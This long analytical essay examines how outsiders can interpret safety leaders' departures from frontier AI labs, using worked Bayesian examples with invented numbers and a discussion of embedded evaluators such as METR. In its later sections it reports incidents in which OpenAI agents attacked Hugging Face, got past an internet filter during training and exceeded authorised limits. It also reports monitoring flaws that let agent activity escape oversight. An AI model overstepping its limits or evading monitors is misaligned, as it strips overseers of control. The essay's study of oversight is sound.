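A court has stronger powers and can order a company to hand over documents, make managers testify under oath, and keep trade secrets under seal. A case against xAI may show how well this works for AI safety staff. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. SB 53 was not yet in force, so he probably has to rely on older law.

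Many such disputes never reach a public trial, because the parties settle or the employment contract requires private arbitration. The three researchers have until about the end of September 2027 to complain to California's Labor Commissioner.

The state's lawsuit might produce some of the evidence sooner. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If a judge orders OpenAI to hand over more, the records could include Korbak's messages to METR, although the state is suing over the attack, not the dismissals.

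## What an outsider can infer from a silent departure

Korbak, Balesni and Wang publicly gave their side within about a week of losing their jobs. A safety leader who leaves quietly leaves outsiders with much less information. Earlier departures show that an explanation can take a long time to come and sometimes reveals little.

| Who left | Known at first | Known later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
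| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, May 2024 | He had a personal project that he would describe later | He founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence | About five weeks |
| Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, May 2024 | "I resigned" | He thought OpenAI put products before safety | Three days |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, February 2026 | A public letter about pressure to set aside "what matters most" | Unclear which pressures he meant | Same day, but vague |
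| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, July 2026 | He had no single reason | Warnings about AI, but apparently no further reason | May still be unexplained |
| Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, July 2026 | Nothing, since neither side announced it | The press reported her exit about two weeks later, without a reason | May still be unexplained |
| Joe Benton, safety researcher at Anthropic, August 2026 | He had left | He feared an AI race and wanted to work on outside checks | Two weeks |
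| Shaya Zarkesh, research infrastructure lead at Anthropic, August 2026 | Little or nothing | He doubted that Anthropic made the world better off | Three months |
| David Robinson, safety transparency lead at OpenAI, autumn 2026 | His reason was "unclear" | He thought OpenAI's culture was too careless | A day after the first report, and about a week after he left |

On a Friday, Business Insider reported that Robinson had left OpenAI the week before, and Mint added that the exact reason remained unclear. The next day, *The Atlantic* published his essay about why he left, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson, who had helped draft the preparedness framework and had overseen safety reports for 12 launches, wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He felt he should have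 stayed and fought for change, but found this next to impossible at the company's pace, Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported.

Anyone who had read his earlier posts could have made a decent guess on the Friday. A month earlier, he had written that OpenAI was changing by the day, "but I do not know whether we are changing fast enough".

Benton (2026), who was about to join the outside evaluator METR, argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. But he described no quarrel with Anthropic's management and wrote that the problem was not specific to one company. So a leader can leave because of safety without a serious dispute with the employer, and an outsider who learns only that someone left "over safety" does not yet know whether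 there was one.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence was good for the world. He added that hundreds of conversations since then had shifted his perspective and strengthened some of his earlier reservations. The letter is good evidence of what he believed in November, but weaker evidence of what he believed when he resigned.

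Sharma published his letter on the day he announced his exit, so his departure was not strictly silent. But Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes a longer extract, in which Sharma wrote that he had seen the same failure to live up to values in himself and in society at large, so it is hard to tell how much of this he meant as criticism of Anthropic. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible" for a while.

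An exit can also look silent from outside even when colleagues know the reason. Landymore reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly after accusing it in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm.

Sutskever's new company promised to protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This fits the complaint Leike had made a month earlier, but it doesn't establish why Sutskever left OpenAI.

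Achiam's explanation for leaving revealed very little. He said that no single thing had driven the decision, that he had been considering it for a while, and that he could now pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a frontier laboratory, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*. By September he was warning that there could be "many" rogue AI systems within a few years, as Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme* reported, but he did not present this as his reason for leaving. In July he had also urged OpenAI to become more democratic and said that the wealth and power involved made it easy to lose focus. Those remarks may hint at a disagreement, or they may be typical of a chief futurist.

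There is even less information about Bakalar's departure. She left at the end of July, less than a year after joining, and the *Financial Times* first reported it on 10 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026). OpenAI thanked her and said that no single owner or team was responsible for AI ethics, but it did not say why she had left.

### Who is missing from the table

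Most of the people in the table eventually said something about safety, but several are in it only because they spoke. Journalists seldom write about a safety manager who leaves for unrelated reasons and never mentions the old job again. The table therefore can't show that silent leavers usually have a safety complaint and will eventually reveal it.

Collections of whistleblowing cases probably underrepresent complaints that failed. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published 22, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous reports through journalists. AIWI found that the company changed something after all six named cases, but someone who complained, achieved nothing and gave up is much less likely to leave a public record for AIWI to find.

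The table also leaves out people with serious complaints who could not talk about them. AIWI repeats an estimate from an online post that OpenAI's old exit agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. Other insiders may have been too frightened to speak. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that could compare news stories containing leaked information with internal messages and documents to identify who had access to it. The table could therefore overstate how often departures involve safety disputes, because it favours people who spoke, or understate it, because it omits people who were afraid to.

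A better record would list every safety leader who left a frontier AI company over several years, including those no newspaper mentioned, and follow each for the same length of time. No such record appears to exist, so the calculation below uses made-up figures.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the reasoning works, and are not estimates for any company.

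Suppose 2,000 companies have one safety leader each, and at a given time 10% of these leaders have a serious unresolved dispute with management over safety. Over the following year, 40% of the leaders with a dispute leave, as do 15% of the others. Among those who leave, 60% of the leaders with a dispute say nothing about their reasons, compared with 90% of the others, who have less to say.

| | Serious dispute | No serious dispute | Share with a dispute |
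|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| The leader leaves | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| The leader leaves and gives no reason | 48 | 243 | 16% |
| The leader leaves and gives a reason | 32 | 27 | 54% |

The departure raises the chance of a serious dispute from 10% to about 23%. A leader is about 2.7 times as likely to leave if there is a dispute as if there isn't one (this is the likelihood ratio). Most leaders who leave still have no serious dispute, because leaders without one outnumbered those with one by nine to one to begin with.

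The silence then lowers the estimate to about 16%. If people with a grievance are more likely to talk than people without one, a leader who says nothing is less likely to have a grievance. An outsider who becomes more suspicious with each week of silence must be assuming that people with a grievance are more likely to stay silent.

The other explanation for silence is usually a contract. If restrictive exit agreements make leaders with and without a dispute equally likely to stay silent, the estimated chance of a dispute stays at 23%. It could rise if the company pays for silence mainly when it fears what the person might say. For example, if 90% of leaders with a dispute stay silent but only 60% of the others do, the chance of a dispute after a silent departure is about 31%. An outsider who does not know what the leader signed should probably stay near 23%, and would learn more by finding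 out about the contract than by waiting for a statement.

An outsider can also infer more from a longer silence. Silence on the first day means very little, because almost nobody has published an essay by then. Benton took two weeks and Zarkesh three months, while William Saunders went from "no comment" to Senate testimony in seven months. The fall to 16% makes sense only for someone who has long been free to speak and still hasn't, and even then the person may be silent because they are ill, loyal or tired.

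A leader who gives a reason for leaving may not have had a serious dispute. In the example, this was true of 27 of the 59 leaders who gave a reason. Some would give an ordinary reason, such as a new job. Others might exaggerate a safety concern because, as Landymore notes, such resignations can advertise the person leaving or a new start-up. The 54% applies only when an outsider knows that the leader gave a reason but not what it was. An outsider who has read the explanation should judge what it says.

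The starting figure of 10% also affects the answer more than the silence does. A silent departure raises a starting figure of 5% to about 9%, and one of 30% to about 43%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same news and still disagree strongly because they had different opinions of the company beforehand. Evidence about the company's conduct, such as a serious incident or a missed safety commitment, belongs in the starting figure, and using it again to explain the departure would count it twice.

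### How often do people leave anyway?

The 15% in the example stands for ordinary turnover. If people leave a company all the time, one more departure means less.

Public figures on turnover are rough. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, about 11% of new staff would leave each year at Anthropic, 12% at Google DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. Zarkesh's remark that "not many people leave Anthropic" is consistent with these estimates.

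If ordinary turnover were 11% and the other invented numbers stayed the same, a departure would raise the estimated chance of a dispute to about 29%. With turnover of 18%, the estimate would rise to about 20%. A departure is therefore somewhat more surprising at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

But these estimates predate most of the events in the table and cover all kinds of staff. Senior safety staff are few, get many job offers and may care more than others about what their employer does. Their turnover can also change sharply from year to year. Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is one former employee's count in an unusually bad year, but it suggests that a company-wide average can be badly wrong for a small group. No frontier AI company appears to publish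 turnover figures for its safety staff.

A silent departure can also be weaker evidence of a dispute when many leaders outside safety are leaving too. Of the ten prominent OpenAI departures in 2026 that Mint listed alongside Robinson's, only three were from safety, ethics or alignment roles (Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar). The others included the chief revenue officer, the chief marketing officer and the head of robotics. In a year like that, ordinary turnover among senior staff might be 35% instead of 15%. Even if the rate among leaders with a dispute also rose, to 50%, a departure would raise the chance of a dispute only from 10% to about 14%.

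### When several leaders leave at once

Three departures can be much more alarming than one. If three safety leaders each decide separately whether to leave, and a dispute over the same problem makes each of them more likely to go, each exit multiplies the odds of a dispute by 2.7. Together, the three exits raise the chance of a dispute from 10% to about 68%. If all three also stay silent, and each silence changes the odds as it did in the first example, the chance is about 38%.

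The calculation assumes that the departures were separate. If a single reorganisation removes three people's jobs, their exits are close to a single observation, and an outsider who knows about the reorganisation learns almost nothing more from the second and third. The outsider learns very little even from the first unless a company with a serious safety dispute is more likely to reorganise in this way than a company without one.

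It is hard to know whether to count OpenAI's departures in the summer of 2026 together. Heidecke, Achiam, Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had earlier led safety teams, all left within a few weeks. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) presented Bakalar's exit as one of several "as safety concerns mount", which encourages readers to count them together.

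Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) gives reasons not to assume that the safety staff who left OpenAI did so over safety concerns. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, were leaving at about the same time. An unnamed source said co-founder Greg Brockman was rebuilding the leadership team before an expected share offering. Another called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Both sources may have been close to management, and neither commented specifically on the safety staff. But a shake-up that also removes the people in charge of sales is unlikely to be mainly about safety.

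However, a shared cause is not always innocent. Managers who are tired of a safety leader's objections may find it easier to abolish the job than to dismiss the person. Outsiders who treat the exit as "just a reorganisation" will then miss the dispute that caused it. An outsider who learns that three exits had one cause should count them as about one observation. Whether that observation is worrying depends on the cause.

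OpenAI's departures probably count as more than one observation and fewer than three. Achiam lost his team in February, months before the July merger changed Heidecke's job, so the same decision does not obviously explain both exits. In the example, two fully separate departures would give 44%, but the turnover among OpenAI's other executives lowers that figure.

Explanations can cluster in the same way. Benton wrote that the resignation of another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, that week had made him want to speak sooner. Robinson described himself as "joining a parade of former colleagues", according to Mint. Each resignation may make the next person more willing to leave, or to explain an exit in the same terms. They may all be sincere, but three people who have read one another's letters provide less evidence than three who reached the same view independently.

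### What studies of other companies found

Research on company directors addresses a similar question with far more data. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz studied what happened to US listed companies after the departure of independent directors, who sit on the board but do not work in management. They focused on surprise departures, roughly those that ordinary retirement would not explain.

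Companies that lost a director in this way later had worse stock and operating performance and made worse acquisitions. They were also more likely to restate earnings, be sued by shareholders or suffer an extreme fall in share price. Share prices tended to fall when the departure became public, so investors already saw it as bad news.

The researchers then tried to find out whether losing the director caused the trouble or whether the director had seen it coming. They looked at directors who had died, because a death removes a director regardless of what the director knew about the company. If the loss itself caused the trouble, similar trouble should have followed the deaths. The evidence fit better with the explanation that departing directors had seen the trouble coming.

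This supports the idea that an insider's unexplained exit can be informative, but it does not mean that most surprise departures precede a disaster. If a departure raised a company's yearly chance of a shareholder lawsuit from 2% to 3% (again, invented numbers), investors would be right to care, but 97 out of 100 such companies would still avoid a lawsuit that year.

The results may not carry over well to safety leaders. An independent director has a part-time job and a reputation to protect, so leaving before a scandal is sensible and involves little sacrifice. A safety leader may have most of their wealth in the company's shares. A conscientious safety leader may also stay to try to prevent trouble they see coming, which would make departures less informative. And a director who leaves early is easy to identify from age alone, while people in their thirties who work in AI change jobs often.

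The outcomes are also harder to count. Accounting restatements and lawsuits are common enough to count across thousands of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and no agreed list of their safety failures. The finding about causes may not apply to them either. A safety leader runs tests and notices problems, so losing one could make a model less safe even if the person left for personal reasons.

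Other research compares the reasons people give when they leave with the reasons they give later. In a 1985 article on exit interviews, Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso reported that 38% of departing employees blamed pay and benefits and only 4% blamed their supervisor. When asked again roughly 18 months later, 12% blamed pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisor.

The obvious interpretation is that people who still needed a reference preferred to complain about money. If so, a polite reason given on the day of departure is weak evidence that there was no dispute, and Achiam's statement that he had no single reason should be treated almost like silence. But the later answers aren't necessarily truer, because people's memories change and, as Zarkesh found, so do their opinions once they spend time with a different group. The study is also four decades old, and its subjects were ordinary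 employees answering questions about their jobs. A safety leader writing for the public has a larger audience to please and may be bound by a contract.

An explanation is most useful when it cites an event before the exit that someone else can confirm. Robinson's post from the month before he left is better evidence of his state of mind than a later account would be, because he had no resignation to justify yet.

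### Evidence that matters more than silence

An outsider can learn more from several other facts than from silence. The table starts with the 16% from the worked example, for a leader who has left without giving a reason, and then adds one fact at a time. The probabilities are invented, except the 29% in the fourth row, which has some basis in OpenAI's record of launches.

| Additional fact | Probability if there is a dispute | Probability if there isn't | New estimate |
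|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent people describe the same dispute | 30% | 2% | 75% |
| The leader had recently lost a veto or the power to review launches | 45% | 15% | 37% |
| The company has named no successor after a month | 50% | 25% | 28% |
| The exit came in the month before a major launch | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| The leader joined an outside evaluator or safety non-profit | 30% | 20% | 23% |

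**Independent accounts that agree** come first because they are direct evidence of a dispute, while everything else on the list is circumstantial. The accounts have to agree on something specific. Benton and Robinson both think that AI companies are not careful enough, but so do many people who have never worked at one. It would be much stronger evidence if two people from different teams separately said that managers had overruled the safety leader about the same test.

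*Fortune*'s reporting came fairly close to independently confirming Leike's complaint about computing power. Its sources may have been his own colleagues, so the accounts were not fully independent, but they concerned a measurable quantity, so OpenAI could have refuted them if they were wrong.

**Lost authority.** A leader who has lost the power to stop or review a launch has an obvious reason to leave, and a disagreement may have caused that loss. When Achiam lost his mission alignment team, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, Platformer reported. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that the company called the change a "routine reorganisation".

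*OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports that Achiam also lost the right to review new products before launch. This would be important if true, but Platformer describes his team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission and mentions no such right, so it is worth looking for another source before relying on the claim.

Losing authority can also lead someone to leave without any dispute. Someone who enjoyed running a team may not enjoy being a futurist. Candela's move is a reason for caution about this explanation, because his job changed at about the time he says he chose to give it up. But an outsider who cares more about the company's checks than the leader's motives has reason to worry about the lost authority either way.

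Companies usually plan for ordinary departures, so a job still vacant after a month suggests that the exit was sudden or that the company did not think the job needed doing. OpenAI had not replaced Bakalar, its only dedicated ethicist, when the press reported her exit, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI's explanation that several research teams share the work may be true, but the company would also have reason to say this if it had decided to drop the job.

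A vacancy is better evidence of the company's priorities than of why the leader left. Even so, senior specialists are hard to hire, and a careful search may take several months. Naming an interim leader with real powers would remove most of the concern that the company is neglecting the role.

A leader who objects to a model may leave shortly before its release to avoid being responsible for it, but companies now release models so often that exits commonly precede a launch by coincidence. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months. At that rate, about 29% of departures on random dates would fall in the month before one of those launches. OpenAI has since said that it releases models more often, so the true figure is probably higher.

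The timing of a departure is better evidence when the leader had a specific role in an imminent launch. Chance is a less likely explanation when a head of testing leaves two days before a decision on a dangerous model than when a policy adviser leaves in the same month. The date the person gave notice is also more useful than their last day at work, which may depend on when shares vest. PC Gamer joked that Sharma's shares might have just vested.

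**Destination.** A leader's next job is weaker evidence than it may seem. With the invented figures, a move to an outside evaluator returns the estimate to 23%, cancelling the effect of the silence. Benton's move to METR fits his stated wish for independent checks on the whole industry, and he reported no dispute with his former employer.

Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where Andrea Vallone, who had worked on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, later joined his team. Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, also formerly of OpenAI, founded a non-profit that urges companies to meet high safety standards, according to 莊's article on a Taiwanese financial news site, *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*. A safety leader who moves to a rival may trust the rival more, or the rival may have offered more money or a better team.

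An outsider should not multiply all these figures together, because several may reflect the same event. For example, a single reorganisation can remove a leader's veto, leave the post without a successor and happen just before a launch. A cautious reader could use the strongest figure and treat the others as minor adjustments.

The strongest reason to suspect a safety dispute in Achiam's case is that he lost his team five months before he announced his exit. This justifies more suspicion than his mild farewell does, but many executives leave after a reorganisation takes away most of their job. In Bakalar's case, the strongest reason is the lack of a successor. However, there is no public sign that she ever had the power to stop a release, and the other senior exits that summer make hers less surprising. Using the invented figures, the probability of a serious safety dispute is below 50% in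 both cases. If a colleague described a specific disagreement, with a date and a decision that OpenAI could confirm or deny, that would change these estimates more than another year of silence from Achiam or Bakalar.

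## Checking whether the safety work continues

An outsider may never learn why a safety leader left, but can still check whether the company is doing the work the leader was responsible for. The checks are the same whether the leader fell ill, took a better job or resigned in protest. They rely mostly on documents that companies already publish.

### What to look at, and when

The list below follows the order in which evidence usually becomes available. The timings are suggestions.

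1. In the first month, find out who has taken over and whom that person reports to. Check whether the appointment is permanent, whether the successor has the same powers, and whether their boss is also responsible for research or launches. If the company has divided the job, list its duties and look for a name beside each one.
2. Save a copy of the current safety framework and compare it with the next version. Look for missing duties, longer deadlines and promises that have weakened from "will" to "may". Only a comparison reveals, for example, that OpenAI dropped the preparedness team's monthly report from its framework in 2025.
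3. When the next major model comes out, compare its safety report with the previous one. Look at which tests staff ran, how long they had, which outsiders took part and which problems remained open.
4. Over about six months, look for a safety decision that cost the company time, money or customers.
5. Put any remaining questions to the board.

For the third step, OpenAI has published a useful baseline. It arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. The company may have a good reason to leave one of these subjects out of a later report, such as a test that every recent model passes easily, but it should give that reason. Reports may omit how long the testers had, so a reader may have to ask the testers.

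The open problems are probably the most useful part of the reports to compare after a departure, because they are the most likely to be lost in a poor handover. If the company said in its last report that it would repeat a doubtful test, the next report should include the result. If a problem disappears from the reports without explanation, staff may have solved it, or the only person tracking it may have left.

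A safety report on a public release can also miss models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should reveal about these models. The list includes how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Companies could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Readers can check a report against the list, though a gap may only mean the company considers the answer confidential.

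A decision that costs the company money, such as delaying a product, is better evidence that safety work continues than a statement of commitment, because a company that has stopped listening to its safety staff can still issue the statement. But companies also delay products because they are unreliable, expensive to run or legally risky. The most convincing evidence would be a case where safety staff recommended in writing that a launch be delayed, other executives wanted to go ahead, and the company waited.

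Some questions for the board need only a date, a number or a short answer:

- Who can now stop a launch over a safety concern, and has anyone done so since the leader left?
- Did the board receive the departing leader's list of unresolved risks, and how many are still open?
- Which planned tests of the latest model did staff shorten, skip or postpone until after release?
- How many safety recommendations has management rejected since the departure?
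- When a monitor catches an AI agent breaking its limits, does it stop the agent or only alert staff, and who approved that arrangement?
- When did directors last meet an outside evaluator without management in the room?

Anthropic's shareholders can now ask such questions at an annual meeting. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed than a journalist to insist on an answer from OpenAI.

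### OpenAI from July to December 2026

OpenAI replaced Johannes Heidecke immediately in July, but only with an interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who reports to the executive in charge of research. David Robinson resigned in the autumn, so outsiders should also find out who now oversees the safety reports for launches.

The comparison of frameworks depends on the revision that OpenAI began that summer. The main rule to check is the one that halts development of a Critical model until OpenAI has decided what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later. The release may have complied with the rule if OpenAI had decided on adequate safeguards by then. A new framework should state what those safeguards are and who judges whether they work.

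METR's *Updates*, the outside evaluator's list of its publications, includes summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other outside groups also test models, so Astra may still have been tested, but someone comparing the two OpenAI models should ask why METR's role changed.

There is better evidence that safety concerns still restrained OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

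The Critical rating also burdened OpenAI with stricter safeguards and limits on who could use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI's thresholds leave room for judgement, so a company determined to avoid the rating might have found a way to rate Astra just below Critical.

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is perhaps the strongest of these examples, because the company held back a product over its own test results. It would be stronger if OpenAI published who recommended the decision and who made it.

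There is also evidence of weakness from the same months. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. A monitor alerted staff but did not stop the model. OpenAI then stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Staff responded firmly, but an agent that works faster than they do could cause a great deal of harm before they read the alert.

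METR and Redwood Research found other flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

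According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its models in about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Even if the allegation is true, the total does not show how serious most of the incidents were.

The evidence does not justify crediting or blaming Heidecke's departure for any of this. METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, less than three weeks after he told staff he was leaving, so most of its flaws probably date from his time in charge. The September failure came later, but OpenAI may have decided months earlier that the monitor would only send alerts. To connect that weakness to his departure, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI made the decision and whether he objected.

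The pauses are also hard to interpret. After a public attack on another company, even a weak safety team might have persuaded management to stop training. Astra was also more capable than its predecessors, so the Critical rating may reflect the model's capabilities more than its testers' resolve. Meanwhile, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, lost several other senior staff and added a member to the board's safety committee, and nobody can observe what the company would have done if Heidecke had stayed.

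The record supports only the conclusion that after July someone at OpenAI could still stop training and hold back a launch. It doesn't show how often safety staff asked for a delay and were refused.

### What embedded evaluators can do

Outside evaluators could help answer that last question. Most have tested models remotely, shortly before release, but some now work inside the companies. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator gets access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to what an employee doing similar work would have, and usually works in the company's offices.

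METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. He found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity could escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

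An evaluator makes a company less dependent on its safety leader by keeping separate notes on which safeguards work and which fixes the company has promised. If the evaluator stays after the leader leaves, they can show the notes to the successor and check whether the company makes the fixes. Staff can also talk to the evaluator, if the company allows it.

Evaluation works best if the evaluators are there all the time. A company that commissions occasional reviews can schedule them for when it expects a good result, and its systems may change soon after a review ends. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and would publish its plan for dealing with the recommendations.

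The paper on embedded assessments also proposes steps for escalating a concern:

1. The evaluators give their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, whom the company makes formally accountable for the response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. If that fails, the most serious concerns go to a government body, possibly in a largely unredacted report. The paper recommends adding this step as embedded assessments mature.

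Evaluators' findings go first to the safety leader, and the paper gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example of a suitable recipient. If that post is empty or only temporarily filled after a departure, a warning may go no further. A company could fix this by naming a deputy in the agreement and letting evaluators go straight to the board whenever the person in the post changes. The paper doesn't cover departures, but its proposal for access to an oversight body would make these terms easy to add.

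It also acknowledges that evaluators can grow too close to the people they assess. It suggests rotating them, making them disclose conflicts of interest and imposing a waiting period before they join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. People also move from companies to evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR in 2026. He knows Anthropic's systems well, which is useful, but if he helped assess them, METR would need to explain how it managed any remaining ties, such as shares.

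### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly criticise those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

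The exclusions cover customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but two versions of the same Reuters story describe them differently. NDTV lists them as off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says METR may have to leave them out of its reports, and limits the architecture exclusion to "certain" details. The difference matters because an evaluator who can see a new design but not publish it can still warn that it makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The Hindustan Times report that Anthropic told staff not to share architectures with METR suggests NDTV's stricter version is right.

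According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access and free model use. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money, though it does need the company's cooperation.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to TechCrunch reporting carried by UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR, and no law appears to require it to keep the evaluators. The ability to publish without approval is less useful if an evaluator fears losing access after a harsh report.

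METR has shown some willingness to publish critical findings. In May 2026, after reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report.

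METR was cautious in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, that it set a "relatively high bar" before contesting redactions, and that it withheld some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships.

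Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, so a safety leader who has given notice could presumably brief METR before leaving. Afterwards, the leader's confidentiality agreement would still apply, and Anthropic does not appear to have said whether METR may interview former employees. The company could easily permit an exit interview with METR as well as one with a director.

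Anthropic allows other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR.

### OpenAI's evaluators

METR and Redwood Research did two pieces of work at OpenAI during the summer of 2026. For one, they investigated the Hugging Face attack, working on site for six days instead of the planned two. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report.

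The other was the test that found the flaws in the monitoring system described above. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each organisation. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had.

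That last term is a problem because readers who don't know a passage is missing can't tell a summary with an important finding removed from a complete one. If they knew, they could ask why it was removed and trust the conclusion a little less. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire improve on this in some ways. The first three evaluate AI models, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

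Apollo's rule on conversations with staff is much stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a departing safety leader told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo could not verify it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

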